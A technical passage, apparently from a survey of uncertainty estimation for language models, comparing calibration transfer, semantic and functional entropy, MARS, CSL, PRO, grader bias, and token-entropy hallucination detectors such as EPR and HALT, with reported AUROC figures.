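Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved the ECE on GSMHard (by 0.209 for Llama), while those fitted on GSMHard made it worse on GSM8K (by 0.189). This is largely because the scores are saturated. When nearly every answer has a score close to 1, a correction can do little except lower all the scores toward the accuracy on the questions used to fit it. GSM8K's questions are easier, so a correction fitted on them lowers the GSMHard scores too little, which still helps, while one fitted on GSMHard lowers the GSM8K scores too much. Even the improved ECE of 0.413 is much higher than the 0.064 from a correction fitted on GSMHard itself.

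Moving a correction between models can also fail because the same score can mean different things for different models. Qwen's final-number scores were even closer to 1 than Llama's, so a score that is ordinary for Llama may suggest an error for Qwen. Qwen's corrections would then lower Llama's scores drastically, which helps on GSMHard, where Llama is usually wrong, but makes the scores far too low on GSM8K, where it is usually right. Applying Qwen's temperature scaling to Llama on GSM8K gave an ECE of 0.824, which equals Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero.

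Ma and colleagues recommend fitting a correction on the same model and on questions of similar difficulty. This is hard for a service that receives a mix of easy and hard questions. If half of Llama's questions came from GSM8K and half from GSMHard, a correction that gave every answer a confidence of 0.59 would have an ECE of almost zero on the mixture, but it would be about 0.24 too low for the easy questions and 0.24 too high for the hard ones.

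## Answers that can be worded in many ways: semantic entropy and weighted tokens

The final number of a mathematics solution has few possible wordings. Most other answers have many, and a model divides its probability among them. Take again the model that gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". The entropy over these wordings is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

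A second model that gives the same three probabilities to Paris, Rome and London also has an entropy of 1.03, although its probability is split between different answers and the first model's is split between wordings of one answer. If we add up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning, the first model has one meaning with a probability of 1 and its entropy falls to 0, while the second model's entropy is still 1.03.

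In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) named the entropy over meanings "semantic entropy". In their example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings and 0.33 over the two meanings.

### How to calculate semantic entropy

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the method works from a sample:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, and record their token probabilities.
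2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they add up to 1.
4. Take the entropy of the groups: −Σ P(group) ln P(group).

For the second step, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" makes no claim on its own. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. The groupings matched the researchers' own labels for 93% of 300 TriviaQA samples and about 95% of 300 samples from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

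The method groups two answers together only if each entails the other, which can be too strict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

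The third and fourth steps follow the 2024 paper. The formula in the 2023 paper instead averages −ln P over the groups with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the newer formula gives 0.33 and the older one gives 1.20, so values from the two formulas are not comparable.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and counts the answers in each group. If seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Marseille, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80. The discrete version performed about as well as the full version.

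Ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy, because an answer with a probability of 0.05 is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the estimate from 100 samples as a proxy for the true value. Like the answer entropy that Anthropic tested, semantic entropy has one value per question, not one per answer.

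### Results on older models

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from 2022, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.802 for the entropy of length-normalized probabilities. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79. The model's ten answers fell into 3.9 groups on average when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

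The sampling temperature matters because the answers have to vary but still make sense. A temperature of 0.5 worked best. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical, the grouping was right only 61% of the time, and length-normalized entropy did better than semantic entropy on CoQA.

The advantage was larger in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, who asked for one full sentence per answer. They used six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 400 questions from each of five collections covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, biology, web searches and arithmetic. These are averages over the 30 combinations:

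| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples and sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy (over wordings, length-normalized) | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Full sentences leave more room for different wordings than TriviaQA's short answers do, which probably explains part of the larger gap.

Neither study compared semantic entropy with the length-normalized probability of a single answer. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared them using five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three question datasets. The average AUROC was 0.735 for semantic entropy and 0.673 for length-normalized probability.

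Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different form, KRAS G12D. A model that has learned a popular misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy is near zero. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Average entropy was very low for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060).

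### Results on newer models

With small open-weight models, semantic entropy still does much better than sequence likelihood on trivia, though less so on medical questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROC values, with sequence likelihood first in each pair:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biology) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 / 0.884 | 0.656 / 0.737 | 0.690 / 0.688 |
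| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 / 0.844 | 0.663 / 0.717 | 0.613 / 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 / 0.752 | 0.647 / 0.777 | 0.635 / 0.701 |

P(True) now compares better with semantic entropy than it used to. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might catch up. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for GPT-4.1, P(True) had the higher AUROC on three of four datasets (0.743, 0.715 and 0.895, against 0.614, 0.646 and 0.625 for semantic entropy). Semantic entropy was better on the fourth, by 0.754 to 0.632. For GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the same family, each method was better on two of the four datasets. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), P(True) did better than semantic entropy on seven of eight datasets for one small OpenAI model.

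The same trend appears within one family of open-weight models. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On one dataset, the AUROC of P(True) rose with model size, from 0.739 to 0.832 to 0.869, while that of semantic entropy stayed between 0.832 and 0.844. On the same dataset, length-normalized entropy, which needs no grouping, beat semantic entropy at all three sizes. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, semantic entropy was the best of the three scores at every size. Grouping answers by meaning therefore does not always improve results, and the older averages overstate its lead for large current models.

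All of these results concern ranking. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because calibration requires the total probability of every way to word the correct answer, which nobody can calculate for free text. Studies can report an ECE if they map the entropy to a score between 0 and 1. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.769 and an ECE of 0.453 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 1B on one benchmark.

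### Programs that do the same thing

Answer entropy failed on HumanEval partly because correct programs can look different, and grouping by entailment does not fix this. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that DeBERTa put almost all programs for a problem into a single group, whether or not they did the same thing. With one exception, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing.

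Their replacement, functional entropy, changes only the test for belonging to a group. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two programs and judges whether they would return the same output for every valid input. The method then counts the programs in each group, as discrete semantic entropy does, and converts the entropy into a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − entropy / ln(number of programs)

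If eight of 11 programs behave one way and the other three behave another, the entropy is 0.59. Its maximum is ln 11 = 2.40, so the confidence is 0.76.

Bouchard and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Gemini 2.5 models on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 database queries in SQL. For each problem they took one program at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC values were as follows:

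| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Least certain token, by entropy | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |

The third score is the highest token entropy at any position in the program. It needs only one program and no judge, yet on Java it performed almost as well as functional entropy. Averaging token entropy over the whole program did worse in all three languages, probably because most tokens are predictable whether or not the program works.

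The judge is another model, which predicts how the programs behave without running them. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the code, programs in the same group nearly always did behave alike (93% to 97%). The judge more often made the opposite mistake of separating programs that did the same thing. This happened to 10% to 18% of Python programs and possibly as many as 45% of SQL queries. Such mistakes raise the entropy and make the model look less certain than it is.

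Functional entropy treats different correct programs as agreeing, but it still gives a perfect confidence score to a model that keeps writing the same faulty program. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that where good tests exist, running them is the better check.

### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as writing one. Another approach keeps the single answer and changes how much each token counts:

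score = exp(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ)

The weights add up to 1. If they are all equal, the score is the length-normalized probability.

MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring), the method of Bakman and colleagues, sets the weights by how much each token contributes to the meaning:

wᵢ = 1/(2n) + uᵢ/2

Half of the total weight is spread evenly over the n tokens, and the other half is divided in proportion to their importance u, which also adds up to 1. To measure importance, the researchers removed one phrase at a time from the answer. A small model trained to grade answers estimated whether the shortened answer was still equivalent to the original. The lower the estimated equivalence, the more important the phrase.

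Suppose a model is asked which planet is known as the Red Planet and replies "Mars is the Red Planet", with a probability of 0.3 for "Mars" and 0.98 for each of the other four words. If each word is one token, the length-normalized probability is 0.77. If "Mars" gets all the importance, its weight is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the other words have weights of 0.1 each, and the score drops to 0.48. Putting nearly all the importance on one phrase is realistic because MARS passes the importance values through a softmax with a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a phrase that scores 0.05 higher than another gets about 150 times its importance.

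MARS works with phrases because the tokens of a name depend on each other. If a model splits "Shakespeare" into "Shake" and "speare", the second token is almost certain given the first, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the name is right. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, moving from single tokens to phrases raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.751. Giving a phrase's importance only to its most certain token lowered the AUROC to 0.699.

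Bakman and colleagues also put the weighted score inside the two entropy methods in place of the length-normalized probability. These are average AUROC values over their 15 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Equal weights | MARS weights |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Entropy over five answers | 0.668 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.735 | 0.742 |

MARS raised the AUROC for a single answer by 0.049 on TriviaQA but only 0.013 on WebQA. It improved semantic entropy least, presumably because grouping answers by meaning already removes much of the effect of wording. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often need several sentences, MARS raised the AUROC for a single answer only from 0.624 to 0.629.

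Contextualized Sequence Likelihood (CSL), the method of Lin and colleagues, takes its weights from the language model itself. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads gives weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it draws from each. CSL uses them in three steps:

1. Show the model the question and its answer, and ask it to reply Y or N according to whether the answer is correct.
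2. Ignore the reply, and read how much attention the last token of this prompt gives to each token of the answer.
3. Divide these values by their sum and use them as the weights wᵢ.

The weights depend on the question. For the answer about Neil Armstrong that mentions a date, a colleague and the Moon landing, a question beginning with "when" moved attention toward the date, and one beginning with "who" moved it toward the people.

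Most attention heads do something unrelated, such as tracking grammar, and Mistral 7B has 1,024 of them. Lin and colleagues therefore used 1,000 labeled questions to find the ten heads whose weights gave the highest AUROC, and averaged those. They tested the method with Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
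|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.886 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.882 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| P(True) | 0.718 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| CSL | 0.901 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.902 | 0.747 | 0.759 |

CSL came close to semantic entropy on two of the three datasets without sampling additional answers. It also did far better than P(True), although both use nearly the same question to prompt the model. For these models, the attention weights during the check of an answer were more informative than the model's judgment of whether the answer was true.

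Part of the gain depends on having labels from the same task. When Lin and colleagues chose the attention heads on CoQA instead, the gain over length-normalized probability shrank from 0.040 to 0.015 on Natural Questions and from 0.019 to 0.009 on TriviaQA. CSL also requires the model's attention values, so someone who receives only logprobs cannot use it. MARS needs only the text, its token logprobs, and a separate model with 110 million parameters.

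### PRO: using only the most probable answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that neither grouping nor weighting is necessary. Their score, PRO (short for "probability only"), uses the sequence likelihoods of the K most probable answers in a sample, with p₁ the highest and p_K the lowest:

PRO = −ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

where the sum runs over the K answers. The formula comes from a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. No answer outside the top K has a probability above p_K, so each of them has a −ln p of at least −ln p_K. Replacing all those unknown values with −ln p_K can only make the total smaller, and the combined probability of the remaining answers is 1 minus that of the top K.

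For the three wordings of "Paris", the two most probable give a PRO of 0.95, close to the full entropy of 1.03. That accurately estimates the entropy over wordings, but the model is certain of the answer. PRO therefore counts variation in wording as uncertainty about the answer, which is the problem semantic entropy was designed to solve.

To set K, PRO keeps every answer whose probability is above a threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues chose for each model and dataset using about 100 labeled questions. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. PRO had the highest average AUROC:

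| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| PRO | 0.739 |
| Sequence likelihood of the top answer | 0.715 |
| Length-normalized probability of the top answer | 0.646 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.618 |

Two of the 15 combinations, both with Llama 2 13B, account for about two-thirds of PRO's lead over the top answer's likelihood. In five others, the chosen threshold was above 0.5. Only one distinct answer can have a probability that high, so PRO reduces to the top answer's likelihood, and the two AUROC values differed by at most 0.002.

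The sample can also contain the same answer several times. In one of the paper's examples, about the sixth US president, "John Quincy Adams" appears three times, each with a probability of 0.455, followed by "John Adams" at 0.159. The paper gives a PRO value of 0.404, which counts the 0.455 three times, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Counting it once gives a PRO value of 1.36. The derivation assumes distinct answers, in which case PRO cannot fall below the value for the top answer alone, here 0.788. If the main experiments treated copies in the same way, PRO also measures how often the model repeats itself, which makes it closer to voting.

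The low figure for semantic entropy also calls for caution, because Kuhn and colleagues' method requires answers sampled in proportion to their probability. Nguyen and colleagues instead used diverse beam search, which looks for probable answers that differ from one another. This may have made the model appear less consistent than it was.

### When a score and a grader share a bias

For free text, researchers usually let a program decide which answers are right, and its mistakes can favor one confidence score over another.

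Nguyen and colleagues, like Kuhn and colleagues before them, used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. The F1 version combines the fraction of the reference that the answer covers with the fraction of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" covers the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its score is

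2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29

Both studies counted an answer as right if it scored above 0.3, so this correct sentence would count as wrong. The sentence also tends to have a lower sequence likelihood than the single word. Sequence likelihood would then seem to have predicted an error, when the score and the likelihood are both low only because the answer is longer.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyzed this problem mathematically. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, their result simplifies to

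measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers marked right that are right, and b the share of those marked wrong that are wrong. With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every score shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the order of the methods survives. If the mistakes are related to the confidence score, no common factor applies. A method can then look better than it is, or worse, and more test questions do not help.

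The researchers then tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed which confidence score came out best. As a check, they also treated the length of the answer as a confidence score. Length was competitive when the grader compared words or used a numerical measure of text similarity, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

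Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. Language-model graders agreed best with the human judgments. But these graders can also be biased, especially if the same model supplies the confidence score, as when a model grades answers it has already scored with P(True).

PRO's results show a pattern that fits this concern. Nguyen and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L threshold for Gemma 7B on SciQ to show that their method stayed ahead:

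| Score (AUROC) | Threshold 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.832 |
| Sequence likelihood of the top answer | 0.726 | 0.755 | 0.823 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

A stricter threshold marks more long but correct answers as wrong. As the threshold rose, the two scores based directly on likelihood improved, while semantic entropy hardly changed. Length may not fully explain this, because length-normalized probability also improved, from 0.751 to 0.818. Santilli and colleagues mention another possible cause that would also affect length-normalized probability, which is that unusual words lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference. The grader compares words at every threshold, so trying several thresholds cannot rule out either bias. PRO's lead over semantic entropy needs to be tested with a different grader.

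This doubt is weaker for the original semantic entropy results. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 graded answers from each dataset by hand and found the grader was right on 96% for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. When they instead required an exact match with the reference, semantic entropy still scored higher on TriviaQA (0.828 against 0.808) but was nearly tied with length-normalized entropy on CoQA (0.675 against 0.673). Bakman and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the grader, and Lin and colleagues counted an answer as right only if two language models agreed it was. Functional entropy has the firmest evidence in this respect, because Bouchard and colleagues graded the programs by running them.

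## Detecting errors from token entropy: EPR and HALT

Token entropy needs only one answer and the log-probabilities returned with it, while semantic entropy needs several answers to each question and P(True) needs a second prompt. Token entropy can also provide information that sequence likelihood doesn't, because it reflects the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write.

In the earlier example, the model gave the token it wrote a probability of 0.5. The entropy was 0.69 when one other token had the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 when fifty other tokens had 0.01 each. If the token is supposed to be a surname, the first case suggests that the model is choosing between two people, and the second that it has little information about who the person is.

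### High entropy without an error, and errors without high entropy

Token entropy can also be high because a sentence could continue in many ways. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself, such as whether someone studied painting, acting or sculpture. Only uncertainty about the fact is a reason to expect a mistake.

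Token entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about which of several acceptable phrasings to use. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that both raise the average token entropy in the same way.

The opposite failure is a false claim with low entropy. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that each token can be likely given the ones before it even when the whole claim is wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often such errors go undetected. They usually sampled ten answers per question, and their uncertainty score combined average token entropy with the variation in confidence across the answers. Among hallucinations where all the answers meant the same thing, so that semantic entropy was zero, between 21% and 56% scored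 lower than the median question without a hallucination, depending on the dataset. An uninformative score would put about 50% below that median, so the score helped on some datasets but not on others.

### The entropy production rate

Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average the entropy over the n tokens of an answer:

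EPR = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

They calculate each H from only the 15 most likely tokens, which leaves out any entropy from the rest of the vocabulary. They use base-2 logarithms, so entropy is measured in bits, and a position where the probability is split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit.

The plain average treats every candidate's contribution alike. A learned version, weighted EPR, gives each rank its own weight:

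S = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₅s₁₅

Here sₖ is the average over all positions of −p log₂ p for the kth most likely token. Logistic regression fits the 16 parameters b₀ to b₁₅ to labeled answers. Moslonka and colleagues intended the method for use with hundreds or thousands of labeled answers, which is realistic for so few parameters.

They tested four post-trained models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, sampling answers at a temperature of 1. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged each answer against the reference. They trained the weights on part of TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and to questions about companies' annual reports. In the last test, the task was to detect whether the model had answered without the relevant document. Each cell gives the AUROC of plain EPR first and weighted EPR second:

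| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.746 / 0.796 | 0.625 / 0.651 | 0.810 / 0.850 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.776 / 0.795 | 0.652 / 0.658 | 0.910 / 0.928 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 / 0.820 | 0.682 / 0.729 | 0.828 / 0.901 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.807 / 0.835 | 0.654 / 0.697 | 0.810 / 0.843 |

Training raised the AUROC in every case, by an average of 0.041 on TriviaQA and 0.031 on WebQuestions. Both versions did worse on WebQuestions, by 0.12 for plain EPR and 0.13 for weighted EPR, so most of the loss comes from entropy being less informative on those questions, not from weights that suit only TriviaQA. The high values in the last column show that entropy rises when a model lacks its source, but they don't show that its answer is wrong.

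Performance leveled off once the method used about 8 to 10 candidates per position. The weight for the second most likely token often had the opposite sign to the other large weights. This may mean that probability split between two candidates is different evidence from probability spread over many. But the contributions of the first two candidates tend to rise together, so their separate weights are hard to interpret.

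Logistic regression also turns S into a number between 0 and 1, which Moslonka and colleagues suggest interpreting as the probability that the answer is valid. Their main measures only test how well the method ranks answers, so the table doesn't show whether that number is an accurate probability. They also built a chatbot interface that uses the weights to mark doubtful tokens in red, but the training labels cover whole answers and don't identify which tokens were wrong.

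Most of the answers were short. In a long answer, averaging can hide a high-entropy token, because one position with an entropy of 3 bits adds 0.6 bits to the average of a five-token answer but only 0.01 bits to that of a 300-token answer.

### HALT: log-probabilities as a time series

An average also discards the order of the tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, keep it by treating the log-probabilities as a time series, like a record of temperature by the hour. At every position, their detector receives the logprobs of 20 tokens (the written one and the likeliest others) and five features calculated from them:

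- **Average log-probability** is the mean of the 20 logprobs.
- **Rank of the chosen token** is 1 if the model wrote its most likely token, 2 if one alternative was likelier, and so on.
- **Overall entropy** is the entropy of the 20 tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.
- **Entropy among the alternatives** leaves out the chosen token and rescales the other 19.
- **Change in decision entropy** compares neighboring positions. Decision entropy considers only the chosen token and its strongest rival, rescaled to add up to 1, and the feature is its increase since the previous token.

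The two positions from the start of this section show why the detector might need several features. With one rival, the entropy among the alternatives is 0 and the decision entropy is 0.69. With fifty equal rivals, 19 of them on the list, the entropy among the alternatives is ln 19 = 2.94, but the decision entropy is 0.10 because no single rival is nearly as probable as the chosen token.

The average log-probability is lower when the distribution is peaked, because it is DeepConf's token confidence with its sign reversed. Shapiro and colleagues describe it as higher, but this error doesn't affect the results, because the classifier learns from the data whether higher or lower values signal a mistake.

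The classifier is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary. It reads the answer in both directions, so later tokens can affect how it processes earlier ones. It then averages its internal values over the 15% of positions where they are largest and converts the result into one score. The detector has about 5 million parameters and takes 10 to 25 minutes to train on one GPU.

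To train and test it, Shapiro and colleagues combined earlier datasets into a benchmark called HUB, with ten kinds of task. The 60,008 training responses cover chat, question answering, summarization and turning data into text. The 8,114 test responses also cover algorithmic, mathematical, symbolic and commonsense reasoning, programming, and world knowledge. In HUB, a mistake in reasoning counts as a hallucination.

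Shapiro and colleagues fed these responses to Llama 3.1 8B, which had not written them, and recorded the probabilities it gave to each successive token. They trained a second detector in the same way with Qwen2.5 7B.

### Trained detectors against untrained averages

The main measure was macro-F1, which requires a yes-or-no decision about each response. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for correct responses. These are the averages over the ten tasks:

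| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HALT, Llama | 0.630 |
| HALT, Qwen | 0.556 |
| Random guesses, weighted | 0.507 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.485 |
| Average change in decision entropy | 0.434 |
| Average entropy among the alternatives | 0.408 |
| Average overall entropy | 0.329 |
| Flagging every response | 0.322 |

LettuceDetect is a classifier with 150 million parameters that reads the words of a response instead of its log-probabilities.

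Much of average entropy's poor performance here comes from the threshold. For each untrained score, Shapiro and colleagues chose one threshold on validation data and used it for all ten tasks, so it could not adjust for differences in typical entropy between kinds of text. On algorithmic reasoning, 32% of the responses were hallucinated. Flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.485 for hallucinated responses and 0 for correct ones, an average of 0.242. Average overall entropy scored exactly 0.242, so its threshold must have flagged every response.

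Training has a much smaller advantage when measured by AUROC, which needs no threshold, than by macro-F1. On RAGTruth, a dataset about using supplied documents, HALT's macro-F1 was 0.657, compared with 0.372 for the average entropy among the alternatives, but their AUROCs were 0.707 and 0.663. This 0.044 difference is about the same as the gain from training EPR on TriviaQA. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth data, reached an AUROC of 0.826. On FAVA, a set of mostly knowledge-based questions, HALT's AUROC was 0.613 and the best untrained average's was 0.539. A method that needs access to the model's attention values scored higher than both, at 0.682.

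Average overall entropy had an AUROC of 0.370 on RAGTruth, which would mean that hallucinated responses usually had *lower* entropy, but this figure may be a mistake. Perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalized probability, had an AUROC of 0.630 on the same data. The two values add up to exactly 1 at the published precision, as do the corresponding values on FAVA. This would happen if the two scores ranked the responses in opposite orders. Entropy and perplexity normally rise together, so one of them may have had the wrong sign.

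Training can also fail to help when there are few labels. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on combinations of token probabilities and semantic entropy, using at most about 160 labeled questions from each dataset. For GPT-5.4, their untrained token score had a higher AUROC than one of these classifiers on five of seven datasets. It also beat standard semantic entropy on all seven (0.745 to 0.481 on SQuAD, a reading test, for example). However, GPT-5.4's service returned only one candidate for each token, so the score could not distinguish between one alternative token and many. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, and the best method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's.

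### New models and new subjects

Shapiro and colleagues argue that each language model is miscalibrated in its own way and so needs its own detector. As evidence, they note that the Llama detector's average AUROC on HUB fell from 0.700 to 0.640 when it was given Qwen's log-probabilities. But the detector trained on Qwen reached only 0.611 with the same input, so the Llama detector ranked Qwen's responses better. The Llama detector's macro-F1 was slightly lower (0.542 against 0.556), so its ranking seems to have transferred better than its threshold.

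The Llama version of the detector transferred to new kinds of task better than the Qwen version. It averaged a macro-F1 of 0.685 on the four kinds of task in its training data and 0.660 on the other six, while the Qwen version dropped from 0.678 to 0.475. The Qwen drop weakens the claim that a detector trained on some tasks will work on others. The Llama version also had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned its design on validation data that included all ten tasks, then reused most of that design for Qwen.

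Even the Llama version did badly on programming. Its macro-F1 there was 0.477, while the untrained entropy among the alternatives reached 0.667.

### Error or style?

Removing one feature at a time gives some idea of which features HALT relies on. Removing the entropy among the alternatives lowered the average macro-F1 the most, from 0.630 to 0.568. Removing the change in decision entropy lowered it to 0.574, and removing any one of the other three features lowered it to between 0.595 and 0.600. A second analysis, which estimated how strongly each input affected the score, ranked the change in decision entropy last. The two analyses conflict on that feature, but both suggest that the relative probabilities of the unchosen tokens matter.

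Neither analysis can distinguish signs of error from a style that often accompanies errors. Because the scoring model didn't write the responses, a low probability may mean only that it would have phrased them differently. If a dataset's right and wrong answers came from different writers, a detector could learn to recognize the writers instead of the errors. About three-quarters of HALT's training responses come from one dataset, HaluEval, so any such difference between its right and wrong answers would strongly influence what HALT learns.

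The size of the scoring model also had little effect. Shapiro and colleagues trained detectors on the log-probabilities of eight models. The average macro-F1 was 0.527 with a 360-million-parameter model, 0.526 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.595 with a 70-billion-parameter model. If HALT mainly detected gaps in the scoring model's knowledge, a far more knowledgeable model should have helped more.

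One of the untrained baselines points to length as a possible explanation. When one averages the change in decision entropy over a response, the intermediate values cancel:

(H₂ − H₁) + (H₃ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₁

Dividing by the length gives a score that depends on at most the first token, the last token and the number of tokens. The score doesn't measure uncertainty in the middle of the response, yet its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.657, only 0.05 below HALT's.

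*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found answer length informative. In its tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, simple length measures matched or beat more complex detectors such as semantic entropy. Differences between writers are less of a concern for EPR, because each model scored its own answers, but wrong answers may still differ from right ones in length and phrasing. A stricter test of either method would compare right and wrong answers of similar length, all written by the scoring model.

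Mallappa's study of mathematics solutions comes closer to such a test, using DeepConf's token confidence instead of entropy. Confidence fell sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the dip had the same shape in correct and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 in correct solutions on MATH500, and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K. Average confidence over a solution therefore partly reflects how often the model reconsiders, which it also does when it reaches a correct answer.

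The order of the values did contain a little information that length could not explain. Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong solutions. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the strength of these fluctuations ranked solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. Combining fluctuation strength with length was no better than using length alone.

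## GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

Post-training changes the token probabilities that all of these scores depend on. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show the model before and after post-training.

### The two plots

OpenAI measured calibration on a subset of MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. For each question, it took the model's log-probabilities for A, B, C and D. It then sorted the options from all the questions into bins by probability and plotted the share of correct options in each bin.

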